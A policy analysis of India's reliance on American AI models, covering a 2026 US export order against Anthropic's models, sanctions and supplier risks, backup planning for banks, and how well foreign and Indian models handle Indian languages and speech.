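The comparison is strongest on where the skilled work happens. The largest AI companies do most of their research and training in the United States and China, so engineers there learn from the failed training runs and most of any profit goes to investors there. This resembles what Naoroji called the moral drain, although no colonial officials are involved. A critic could answer that India also buys its airliners from Boeing and Airbus, and few people would call that colonial. Countries gain by specialising, and India has done well from software services. But dependence on AI could be broader, since banks, courts and schools may all come to rely on it. A country without the relevant skills would then be weak in many industries at once.

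### What India pays, and what it earns

OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their Indian revenue, so any estimate relies on assumptions. The estimate below is meant to be generous and uses an exchange rate of 90 rupees to the dollar.

| Who pays | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 5 per cent of 200 million ChatGPT users pay 399 rupees a month | ₹4,788 crore, or $0.5 billion |
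| Employers | 3 million technology workers, about half the industry, at $50 a month each | $1.8 billion |
| Total | | $2.3 billion |

The 200 million is an extrapolation from OpenAI's statements, and 5 per cent is roughly the share of ChatGPT users worldwide who paid in 2025, according to press reports. The consumer figure is probably too high. Sensor Tower put worldwide spending inside generative AI apps at a little over $5 billion in 2025, and India's 1 per cent share would be about $50 million, excluding subscriptions bought on the web. The figure for employers could be too low, since a programmer who runs AI agents all day can use far more than $50 worth of tokens a month. The estimate also leaves out AI sold as part of cloud services and office software. Doubling the total to allow for all this gives a little under $5 billion.

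India's technology industry exported about $224 billion of software and services in the year to March 2025, according to its trade body, Nasscom. On the central estimate, India pays foreign AI companies about 1 per cent of that amount. The payment is about 0.06 per cent of a national income of around $4 trillion. As a share of income, that is less than a twenty-fifth of Naoroji's lower estimate of the drain. If 100 million Indians subscribed at 399 rupees a month, the low end of the hopes that the analyst at TechArc described, they would pay about $5.3 billion a year, which India could easily afford.

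The bigger danger is to the exports themselves. Indian software companies won their markets much as Indian weavers did, through skilled work at far lower wages than in the West. Broadberry and Gupta's calculations show how a machine can wipe out that kind of advantage. If AI lets an American programmer do the work of ten, an American bank has less reason to hire a team in Bengaluru, however low its wages. A 5 per cent fall in technology exports would cost India about $11 billion a year, nearly five times the estimated payments to foreign AI companies. The likeness between India's programmers and its weavers may be closer than the one Raghavan draws between its data and cotton.

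Those programmers have an option that the weavers lacked. Britain banned the export of most textile machinery until 1843, whereas Tata Consultancy Services and Infosys can use Claude today and become more productive along with their foreign competitors. But they are renting it, and an Indian company that builds its work on Claude can use it only as long as Anthropic and the American government allow. A Bombay mill owner who had bought a British loom could keep weaving no matter what London decided.

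## Can India be cut off from foreign AI?

On 12 June 2026, the American government ordered Anthropic to stop every foreign national from using its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company switched both off for everyone, including Americans, and did not restore general access to Fable 5 until 1 July.

### The June order and its reversal

Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 three days earlier. They are the same model with different safeguards. Fable 5, the general version, refuses many requests that could help a hacker. Mythos 5 refuses fewer, and Anthropic gave it only to members of Project Glasswing, a group of vetted organisations that use it to find and fix weaknesses in software.

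The order was an export control, a legal limit on giving a technology to foreigners. It also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees, because American law can treat sharing controlled technology with them as an export. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it closed both models to everyone. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept running.

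The government needed very little procedure. The Commerce Department sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. S&P Global (2026) reported that Jeffrey Kessler, head of the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that such letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. The law firm Greenberg Traurig called this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, meaning one of the most capable foundation models of its time, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

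The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company later traced the concern to a report by researchers at Amazon, who had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. Kessler told Congress that his bureau had acted on the government's own evaluation of the risks. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the administration also feared Chinese and Russian military or intelligence agencies could misuse advanced models.

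Anthropic replied that the weakness was minor and that less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could produce the same results. It argued that if the government recalled models over flaws this small, nobody could release a frontier model. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Outsiders cannot easily judge how serious the weakness was, because Anthropic was defending its own product and Kessler did not describe the government's findings in the exchanges S&P Global reported.

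The administration was already in a dispute with Anthropic. Earlier in 2026, the company refused to let the American military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. The day after the order, David Sacks, Donald Trump's former AI adviser, accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026).

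But the quarrel cannot be the whole explanation, because OpenAI faced limits in the same month. According to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026), OpenAI confirmed on 26 June that it was under pressure from the administration and would first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. OpenAI said it did not think this should become "the long-term default".

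The American government lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that his department could reimpose the restrictions if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Some American organisations had regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June, but foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for access when the controls ended.

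The order confirms Raghavan's claim that a foreign government can take a model away from Indian users. Washington did it overnight, without accusing India of anything. But Americans lost the models too, so the episode is weak evidence that Washington would single out India. It also provides little evidence about services that Indians have come to rely on, because nobody had used Fable 5 for more than three days.

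A future order could be harder on foreigners. American customers who lost Fable 5 in June had a reason to want the order reversed. Greenberg Traurig has since advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. If Anthropic and OpenAI build such checks, Washington could cut off only foreigners and would be under less pressure to settle quickly.

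### Indian companies and Washington's assurances

Indian companies suffered little immediate harm. Business Today reported that most were still moving from pilots to production and that the large IT services firms had more than one supplier. Tata Consultancy Services also worked with OpenAI and the French company Mistral AI, while Wipro and Tech Mahindra used OpenAI's models through Microsoft. One analyst expected a slower effect, because a multinational that cannot run the same model in all its offices may hesitate to invest in it.

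India had more at stake in cybersecurity. In early June, days before the order, NDTV Profit reported that India had joined a select group of countries with access to Mythos Preview, an earlier version of Mythos (cited in The Wire). Free Press Journal's *Few Indian Entities Get Access To Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026) described the recipients as a small number of undisclosed organisations. The order did not name Mythos Preview, so these organisations may have kept their access.

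The Indian government still wanted access a month later. IANS's *India in talks with US to access Anthropic's AI model* (2026) reported on 3 July that the government was asking Washington for a place in Project Glasswing so that it could test India's critical digital systems. Ten days later CERT-In, the national cybersecurity agency, was running its tests using substitutes with about 60 to 70 per cent of Mythos's capabilities, according to IANS's *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026). Even if that estimate is rough, it suggests that India could keep testing its systems without Mythos but would probably miss some weaknesses that Mythos would find.

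India raised the June order with American officials at a summit of Pax Silica, a US-led group that wants AI supply chains without China. S. Krishnan, the senior civil servant at India's IT ministry, gave two accounts of the reply on 25 June. *US assures India over AI ‘kill switch’ as ‘Pax Silica’ expands* (Seth, 2026) quotes him as saying "Access to technology, once it is provided, will not be cut off," and adding "I think that was an assurance". In *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (ANI, 2026), he said the Americans had explained how they would ensure that access "will not be an issue" for "trusted partners".

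Neither version commits the US government to much. A pledge about access "once it is provided" does not oblige it to provide the next model, and it decides who counts as a trusted partner. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state and the American official who spoke publicly, was more careful. He described "very sensitive national security discussions" and a "gradual, measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models, according to Times of Oman's *US pursuing measured approach on Anthropic AI models, in talks with India* (2026). Five days after Krishnan spoke, Lutnick reserved the right to restrict the same models again.

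### New rules and agreements since July

No published American rule or agreement with India since July appears to give Indians a right to keep using an American model.

Trump had set up the main framework on 2 June, in an executive order that invites AI developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, pointed out that the order says nothing in it authorises mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department used its older export powers to require Anthropic to get a licence. Kessler told Congress in July that companies now know his bureau has "tools" it can use if they stay outside the framework. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls the result "voluntary" in name only.

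The Trump administration may also be choosing who gets new models. Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC in July that it was dictating which companies could use the latest frontier models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). A White House official denied that the administration approves private companies' releases. The government completed its framework for testing AI models in August but did not publish it (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). In mid-October it was still unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). If it does, CERT-In could need Washington's agreement as well as Anthropic's.

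In November the Commerce Department issued a rule on advanced chips and remote computing. The rule adds a licence requirement for five countries, and India is not among them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), though the department can add others. The rule also formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The government never enforced that Biden-era regulation, which would have required a licence to send the parameters of the most advanced closed models to most countries, including India. Its end removes one legal obstacle, but the June letter did not depend on that regulation.

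India also signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, with the United States and eight other countries. Its aims include making supply chains more secure and protecting critical technologies from unauthorised access and misuse, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India Joins US-Led Pact on AI Supply Chains* (2026). Outlook India's *India Joins US-Led San Francisco Declaration To Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reported that Helberg said it covers semiconductors, minerals, energy and manufacturing. Signing may help India count as a trusted partner, but a commitment to keep technology from unauthorised users is not a promise to keep supplying it to India.

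Washington's wish to sell American AI abroad may protect India more than any of these documents. Kerry (2026) argued in *The Trump administration’s embargo on Anthropic’s latest models scorches its hopes* that the June order undermined this export policy. Foreign customers who lose trust in American suppliers can turn to Chinese open-weight models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment called these models "an attractive back-up" for some uses in Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). But he doubted that this would make the administration reconsider, because no other country comes close to the United States in building data centres or producing chips.

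### Sanctions and the Nayara refinery

Governments can also cut off a single Indian company by sanctioning it. Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, owns about 49 per cent of Nayara Energy, which runs a large oil refinery at Vadinar in Gujarat. The European Union sanctioned Nayara on 18 July 2025 as part of its measures against Russia, and four days later Microsoft suspended the company's email and Teams accounts.

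India does not recognise unilateral sanctions, and no Indian authority had asked Microsoft to act. Nayara sued in the Delhi High Court, arguing that it had paid for its licences and that neither Indian nor American law required the suspension. It also moved its email to the Indian company Rediff. Microsoft restored the accounts on 30 July, about eight days after suspending them.

Microsoft suspended email rather than AI, but an AI supplier could close an account in the same way, even if its servers were in India. The case also shows that a European rule can affect an Indian company through an American supplier.

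Few companies face this risk. Nayara had a Russian shareholder and dealt in Russian oil, while most Indian banks, hospitals and ministries have no similar ties that would attract sanctions. The lawsuit may have helped restore the service, because American law did not stop Microsoft from doing so. An Indian judge could do less about an order like the one in June, since Anthropic would have broken American law by ignoring it.

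### When a supplier changes its terms

An Indian customer can lose access to a foreign model without any government acting, because AI companies retire old models, change prices and choose their customers. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, an American coding company, less than a week's notice before cutting most of its direct access to Claude. Press reports at the time said that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, and Anthropic did not want to supply a rival. An Indian company that built a product on Claude and began to compete with Anthropic could lose access too.

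Conditions of use can also shut out some customers. To use Fable 5, customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days so that it could investigate attempts to get around the safeguards. A bank that had promised its clients zero data retention could not have used the model on those terms, even if the US government allowed it. When Fable 5 returned in July, Anthropic included it in several subscriptions for only a week, up to half of each user's weekly limit, and then charged for it separately.

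Competition limits how far a supplier can raise prices or tighten terms. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the November model at $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor. Commercial changes are probably the most common way to lose a model but also the easiest to survive, because a rival usually wants the business. They do the most harm when a customer has built its software around one supplier's tools and has never tried another's.

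### Models that the laboratories hold back

An AI company can also decide not to sell its strongest model to the public. Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it judged that no existing safeguards were good enough for a wide release. Less than three months later, it released Fable 5 to the public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). In September it again split its new models, selling Fable 5.1 to everyone and limiting Mythos 5.1 to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

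The next delay may be longer. On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that Anthropic and OpenAI had internal models far more powerful than their public ones. Many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release the strongest of these models, and staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back.

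Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had also delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei attributed the training delay to security and alignment (making a model behave as intended). He did not mention nationality, and American and Indian hospitals both have to wait for the next model.

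When a laboratory withholds a new model, Indian users keep the access they already have. But a second supplier cannot fill the gap if it is also withholding its best model, and an Indian model could do so only if it were as capable as the ones Anthropic and OpenAI withhold. The delay matters most in security, because a government that can use a Mythos model finds vulnerabilities in its payment systems earlier than one that has to wait for the public version. India's practical remedy is to get its agencies onto the list of vetted partners, though the US government has a say in who is on it.

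India also has a reason to favor the delay. If a model could break into banks and Anthropic released it before its filters worked, Indian banks would be among the targets.

### Two banks in June

Two hypothetical banks in Mumbai illustrate the value of a backup. Each receives 10,000 written complaints a day. A Claude model reads each complaint, drafts a reply, and passes 500 difficult ones to staff. If the model stops, the staff can handle 2,000 a day.

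One bank has a contract only with Anthropic. A second bank also uses Anthropic, but keeps an open-weight model on machines in Mumbai and tests it once a month by running a thousand old complaints through it and checking the replies. Both banks set their software to use Anthropic's newest general model automatically, so both moved to Fable 5 on 9 June. Greenberg Traurig warned companies about this setting. A careful bank would have tested the new model for weeks before switching, and would not have been affected when Fable 5 disappeared.

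On the morning of Saturday 13 June, requests to Fable 5 fail at both banks. Engineers switch the software back to Opus 4.8, which the banks had used until Tuesday and already trust. Both banks are answering complaints again by the afternoon, so the backup has made almost no difference.

If Washington had suspended every Claude model for the same period, the bank that relies on Anthropic would have had to find a new supplier, negotiate a contract, review the supplier's security, rewrite its instructions for a different model and test the results. At a regulated bank, this could easily have taken longer than the suspension. Meanwhile, 8,000 complaints would have gone unanswered each day, leaving a backlog of 144,000 after the 18 days from 13 to 30 June. If the bank bought Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud, it might have waited even longer, because Anthropic restored its own service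 before the cloud versions.

The neighbouring bank switches to its open-weight model on Saturday. That model is weaker and passes 1,500 complaints a day to staff, three times the usual number but within the 2,000 they can handle. Some replies are worse, but no backlog builds up.

Even the unprepared bank recovers fairly quickly. Once Claude is back, it can draft replies to the backlog in a day or two. At the usual rate, about 7,200 of the complaints need staff, who can handle an extra 1,500 a day and so finish in five days. Customers can go to the Reserve Bank of India's ombudsman if a complaint is unanswered after 30 days, which the bank narrowly avoids. If the model had been screening card payments for fraud, the bank could not have caught up, because thieves would already have spent the money. A backup is therefore most useful for work that cannot wait.

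Eight GPUs at an assumed rent of $2 an hour each would also cost the bank about $140,000 a year if it kept them running, not counting pay for whoever runs the monthly tests. The bank could save most of this by renting GPUs only in an emergency, but hundreds of other Indian companies might be looking for them on the same Saturday.

A backup contract with OpenAI would have worked in June, because the US government limited only the new GPT-5.6 models, not the older ones. The contract would fail if the government restricted all American models at once, but the model on the bank's own machines would keep running.

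## Do foreign models serve speakers of Indian languages worse?

Since February, Raghavan has argued that foreign models serve speakers of Indian languages worse. A bank can lose customers if its foreign model misreads their Marathi, even if the bank never loses access to the model. On written language, the recent evidence mostly goes against him. Foreign models still do somewhat worse in Indian languages than in English, but they usually beat Sarvam's models in those languages. Sarvam leads in speech recognition, by a small margin over Google.

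### Why Marathi is harder than English

Models have far less Hindi than English web text to learn from. FineWeb, a public collection of English web text, has more than 14 trillion words, while the Hindi part of its multilingual successor has 11.17 billion, according to NVIDIA and AI4Bharat's *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026). That is about 1,250 English words for every Hindi word.

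Some knowledge is hardly written down. The Ho people of Jharkhand cook the yellow blossom of the amaltas tree, which they call *hari ba*. When someone asked an AI model for the recipe, it treated the name as a misspelling and gave instructions for stir-frying vegetables, according to Shaastra's *AI for India* (2026).

Many people also type Indian languages in Latin letters, writing *aap kaise hain* for "how are you?" in Hindi. *The Invisible Gap* (Sharma, Meesala and colleagues, 2026) reports that 83 per cent of the Hindi and 73 per cent of the Telugu in one collection of patients' WhatsApp messages was in Latin letters. It cites earlier work in which models classifying messages in Latin letters scored up to 24 points lower than on the same languages in their own scripts.

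Dialects and mixed speech add to the difficulty. Prasanta Ghosh, who leads a speech-collection project at the Indian Institute of Science, told Shaastra that Telugu in Visakhapatnam differs greatly from Telugu in Anantapur. Ho speakers borrow words from Hindi, Odia and Sadri but keep their own sentence structure.

Models can also misinterpret sentences even when they handle the individual words correctly. In Hindi, *kal* can mean "yesterday" or "tomorrow", and the listener has to work out which. In another example, a woman politely declines an invitation by saying "Let's see, I'll try", but models tested in *VakyArth* (Singh, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) predicted that she would come.

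### What the same message costs

Before a model processes a message, a tokenizer splits it into tokens from a fixed list. A program usually builds the list by starting with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merging the most frequent adjacent pair in a large sample of text. If the sample is mostly English, a word like "market" becomes one token, while few Marathi words are common enough to get their own. Each character in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi, also takes three bytes, compared with one for an English letter. A rare Marathi word can therefore break into more tokens than it has characters.

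The usual measure of how efficiently a tokenizer encodes a language is fertility, the number of tokens per word. In *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026) measured it for the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o and kept for GPT-5, using 13,732 social media posts in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English in Latin letters, and their English translations. Fertility was 1.36 in English and 1.61 in Hinglish, and the Hinglish posts had 8 per cent more words. A post of 100 English words therefore takes 136 tokens, while its Hinglish version takes about 174 (108 words at 1.61 tokens each) and costs 28 per cent more at the same price per token.

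Fertility alone would have put the difference at 18 per cent, because it ignores the extra words. It can also exaggerate how many tokens a language needs if that language puts a lot of meaning into long compound words, as *Fewer Words, Not Fewer Tokens* (2026) points out for Sanskrit. A fairer measure is how many tokens the same text takes in each language. The table gives this as a multiple of the English figure, from Arimbur and colleagues' count of 2,009 professionally translated sentences.

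| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Sarvam 30B and 105B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Bengali | 5.90 | 1.72 | 1.21 |
| Marathi | 5.04 | 1.82 | 1.39 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Punjabi | 7.92 | 2.62 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

When OpenAI replaced GPT-4's tokenizer, it removed most of the token penalty for the larger languages, but much less of it for Odia and none for Santali. Sarvam's current tokenizer treats languages most evenly of the nine the three researchers tested. The researchers work at Havon AI, a Mumbai company with its own tokenizer, so they had no obvious reason to favor Sarvam.

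The extra tokens cost most users little. Suppose the farm advice line handles 100,000 typed chats a month, each of which would take 800 tokens to read and 400 to write in English. At list prices in November 2026, GPT-5 mini would cost about ₹9,400 a month in English, ₹17,100 in Marathi and ₹47,300 in Odia. Each Marathi chat would cost less than 8 paise more than an English one. Sarvam's 105B model would handle the Marathi chats for ₹5,000 a month, mainly because Sarvam charges less per token, which makes it much cheaper in English too. The extra tokens also make the farmer wait longer for her answer and limit how much Marathi the model can take in at once.

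A model built in India can still have a tokenizer that handles Indian languages poorly. Sarvam built an earlier model, Sarvam-M, on one from the French company Mistral AI and kept Mistral's tokenizer, which needs almost 13 times as many tokens for Odia as for English. The tokenizer for Google's Gemini does well in some Indian languages. In Bengali, it was 24 per cent more efficient than GPT-4.1 Mini's, according to *When Data is Scarce, Prompt Smarter* (2025).

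### Tests of written language

Sarvam recently scored below foreign models in outside researchers' tests of facts about India, where an Indian model might be expected to do better. For *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2*, Jain, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) took 3,471 questions from Indian textbooks, exam guides and reference books, and translated them into 19 Indian languages. In English, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 86.9 per cent correctly, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B 62.2 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini 60.1 per cent and Sarvam 30B 48.7 per cent.

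Sarvam 30B also trailed Gemma, a model of similar size, in every Indian language in which the researchers compared them. In Marathi, Gemma scored 60.7 per cent and Sarvam about 35. In Hindi, Gemma scored 66.9 per cent, higher than in English, while Sarvam fell to about 39. Gemini's lead is less reliable because the researchers used Gemini 2.5 Flash to write and screen the questions. They did not test Sarvam's larger model.

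That larger model, Sarvam 105B, did no better against foreign rivals in two other tests. One of them, *IndicDBBench* (2026), measures whether a model can turn a question into a working database query, a task a bank or ministry might automate. The models scored as follows on a sample of 500 tasks.

| Model | English | Average of Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Tamil and Telugu | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.2% | 48.1% | 6.1 points |
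| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.8% | 44.3% | 6.5 points |
| Sarvam 105B | 20.0% | 13.0% | 7.0 points |

All three models do worse in Indian languages than in English. But GPT-5.6 Luna is more than twice as likely to produce a correct query when asked in Marathi or Tamil as Sarvam 105B is when asked in English. Much of Sarvam's deficit therefore comes from weakness at the task rather than the languages.

The other test is Singh and colleagues' set of 578 items on implied meaning in Hindi, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam. Native speakers wrote the items, and the models received them in Latin letters. Gemma 4 31B came first of five models, ahead of Sarvam 105B, which has more than three times as many parameters. In one item, a Tamil mother tells departing guests to "wet your hands and go", an invitation to stay for a meal. None of the five models identified the invitation, and Sarvam's interpreted the phrase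 as advice on hygiene.

In *Inspect India Evals* (2026), by contrast, Sarvam-M had the best average over six tasks, 74.4 per cent, just ahead of Gemma 2 27B at 72.1 per cent. Sarvam-M scored 60 per cent on Indian culture, and no foreign model scored more than 30. But the foreign models were small, older and open-weight, and most of the scores fall in steps of 10 or 20 points, which suggests that each task had only a few questions. Sarvam-M is also a French model that Sarvam adapted, so its success supports adapting foreign models.

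None of these researchers compared Sarvam with the strongest foreign models of late 2026, such as GPT-6 or Claude Fable. Sharma and colleagues tested models closer to that level, but none from Sarvam. They had models answer in Hindi, Telugu and Kannada written in Latin letters, and native speakers gave 72 of the responses a score out of 12. GPT-5.5 averaged 10.73, Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 9.30 and Qwen3.5-35B, a Chinese open-weight model, averaged 4.48. Across all the models, Hindi scored 9.42, Kannada 7.11 and Telugu 6.89. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched to Telugu script in 16.9 per cent of its Telugu answers, and Qwen gave about a sixth of its Kannada answers in English. Only one person rated each language, and the researchers deliberately chose many difficult responses, so small differences mean little. The gap between Hindi and the two southern languages is probably real, because automatic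 scoring of all 142 responses per model also put Hindi first.

### What the companies report about themselves

*Introducing IndQA* (2025) describes OpenAI's own test of Indian languages and culture. OpenAI worked with 261 Indian experts on the test's 2,278 questions, which cover subjects from food to law in 12 languages, including English and Hinglish. The experts also wrote marking criteria for each question, which another model uses to check answers. GPT-5 scored below 40 per cent, according to the website Parameter.

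OpenAI kept only questions that most of its strongest models had failed, including GPT-5 for some of them. This selection lowered GPT-5's score, so the low score is not evidence that the model is bad at Indian languages. OpenAI also warns against comparing scores across languages, because each language has different questions. IndQA is useful mainly for tracking whether later models improve.

Sarvam tests its models on IndiVibe, in which people say which answers they prefer, and has published a score for its 30B model on MILU, a test of understanding in Indian languages. According to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), it did not publish a MILU score for its 105B model. The paper also found that Indian developers use different tests and mostly report their own results. Buyers therefore cannot easily compare the scores.

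In February 2026 Sarvam said its document-reading model, Sarvam Vision, had scored 84.3 per cent on the olmOCR-Bench test, ahead of Gemini 3 Pro. The test uses English documents, so the score doesn't show how well the model would read, for example, a Marathi land record.

### Tests of speech

Researchers score speech recognition by word error rate, which is the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. If the farmer says ten words and the system gets one wrong, the rate is 10 per cent. A system that adds many words can score above 100 per cent.

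*Voice of India* (Bhogale, Dhir and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of the recent speech tests, with 536 hours of unscripted phone conversation in 15 languages from 36,691 speakers. It compares 14 systems and counts several spellings of the same word as correct. Sarvam Audio had the lowest error rate in 12 of the 15 languages.

| Word error rate | Sarvam Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-4o Transcribe |
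|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 5.0% | 6.0% | 33.9% |
| Bengali | 6.1% | 8.5% | 44.9% |
| Marathi | 9.4% | 10.7% | 55.6% |
| Tamil | 14.2% | 15.7% | 64.2% |
| Odia | 14.0% | 20.9% | 72.5% |
| Bhojpuri | 20.9% | 18.4% | 49.0% |

In a thousand words of Marathi, Sarvam would get about 94 wrong and Gemini 107, a difference few callers would notice. They would notice the difference in Odia, and certainly the errors of GPT-4o Transcribe, an older OpenAI system that is close to useless here. A general claim that "foreign" speech recognition fails Indians would therefore be true of GPT-4o Transcribe but false of Gemini.

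*Voice of India* has three authors who have also published with Sarvam employees, which might raise doubts about its ranking. But *SraVaani 1.0* (Pulikodan, Basu and colleagues, 2026), by a group at the Indian Institute of Science working with Google's support, found the same order. Across 17 languages, the average error rate was 33.9 per cent for Sarvam's Saaras v3 and 39.4 per cent for Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper model than Gemini 3 Pro. The two tied in Hindi. Much of Sarvam's lead comes from 20 minutes of Manipuri, on which Gemini's error rate was 103.4 per cent. Without Manipuri, the averages are 33.6 per cent for Sarvam and 35.4 per cent for Gemini.

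The ranking changes again when the speech is about farming. *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Indian Languages in Agricultural Contexts* (2026) found that Google's speech service made the fewest errors in Hindi, with 16.2 per cent of words wrong, and in Telugu, with 33.2 per cent against Sarvam's 46.5. In Odia, Microsoft got 35.1 per cent of words wrong, Sarvam 35.8 and Google 70.7. Sarvam did better in Telugu when the researchers gave more weight to farming terms, which matter most for an advice line. In Telugu and Odia, even the best system got about a third of the words wrong. An advice line would do well to choose a supplier for each language and have the system repeat the question back to the caller.

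Bhogale, Anand and colleagues' *Vimarsha* (2026) tested ten systems on about 100 hours of speech in all 22 official languages. Sarvam employees helped write it, so it belongs with the companies' own tests, but AI4Bharat's free IndicConformer made the fewest errors, with Sarvam's systems close behind. Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was over 5 points higher for speakers with no schooling than for graduates, a gap that largely disappeared with the Indian systems. If that result holds up, it is one of the better arguments for Indian speech models, since people without schooling have the most to gain from a service they can talk to.

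Indian and American companies both do badly outside the official languages. On 32 languages and dialects that neither company claims to support, Pulikodan and colleagues measured average word error rates of 73.6 per cent for Sarvam and 67.8 per cent for Gemini. Their own model averaged 50.2 per cent. In Garo, a language of the north-east, its error rate was 9.5 per cent, compared with 106.2 per cent for Sarvam (the rate can exceed 100 because added words count as errors). Their model did better partly because they trained and tested it on recordings from the same project.

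### How researchers collect speech district by district

Those recordings come from Project Vaani, which Ghosh leads. Data companies such as Karya and Megdap work with charities, self-help groups and district officials to recruit local people, and show them pictures of a nearby bridge, temple or river. Each person describes the picture aloud, and some also talk about the place's history or festivals. The collectors used up to 2,000 pictures in each district. Transcribers write down some of the recordings so a model can learn which sounds match which words.

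Ghosh used pictures instead of written sentences because people who cannot read can take part, and because people tend to lose their local dialect when reading aloud. He also organised the work by district rather than language, since people may not label their speech as a linguist would. A speaker of Angika, for example, may say she speaks Maithili, the better-known language nearby. By the time Pulikodan and colleagues used the collection, it had more than 31,000 hours of speech from 165 districts and 105 languages.

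For *Voice of India*, the researchers instead recorded pairs of people talking by phone about everyday subjects. They divided the country into 139 regional clusters and sampled speech from each in proportion to its population. Native speakers checked each machine-made transcript, and others reviewed it six more times.

This work only partly fits Raghavan's picture of raw data leaving for foreign factories, because the speakers know they are supplying data and the collectors usually pay them. But the customers can be Indian or foreign. Anthropic has put together better training data for Claude in ten Indian languages and is working with Karya on tests in fields such as agriculture and law. Karya co-founder Manu Chopra told Shaastra that he wants to avoid a system in which communities contribute data "and someone else makes all the money".

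### Do most Indians want AI in their own language, and by voice?

Raghavan gave no source for his figure that almost 57 per cent of people prefer to use AI in their own language. It may come from an early 2025 report by the trade body IAMAI and the research firm Kantar, which found that 57 per cent of India's urban internet users preferred online content in regional languages. If so, the figure measures preferences for online content rather than AI, and it excludes rural users. The share of people across India who want AI in their own language could be higher.

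He also listed "voice first" among four things that will decide how fast India takes up AI. Nandan Nilekani, the chairman of Infosys and another architect of Aadhaar, considers voice the only practical way to give all Indians equal access, according to Business Standard. He is plainly right about some people, since hundreds of millions of Indians still use basic phones and about a fifth of those aged seven and over cannot read or write.

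It is less clear that voice must be the main interface for everyone else. ChatGPT gained its huge Indian audience as a service people mostly type into. Businesses are still cautious about voice, with 31 per cent of organisations using it in limited production and 13 per cent across several kinds of customer contact, according to IANS's *Voice AI adoption scales up in India* (2026). Voice also adds a step that can go wrong. If the speech model transcribes the name of a crop incorrectly, the language model will give advice about the wrong crop even if it works well.

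### Better data or a new model?

The gap with English is closing fastest in the most widely spoken Indian languages, and foreign companies are responsible for much of that progress. A better tokenizer cut OpenAI's token penalty for Marathi by nearly two-thirds, and Gemma 4 now answers questions about India better in Hindi than in English. The gap remains wide for speech outside the main languages, for Odia and Santali text processed by OpenAI's tokenizer, and for meaning that depends on local custom.

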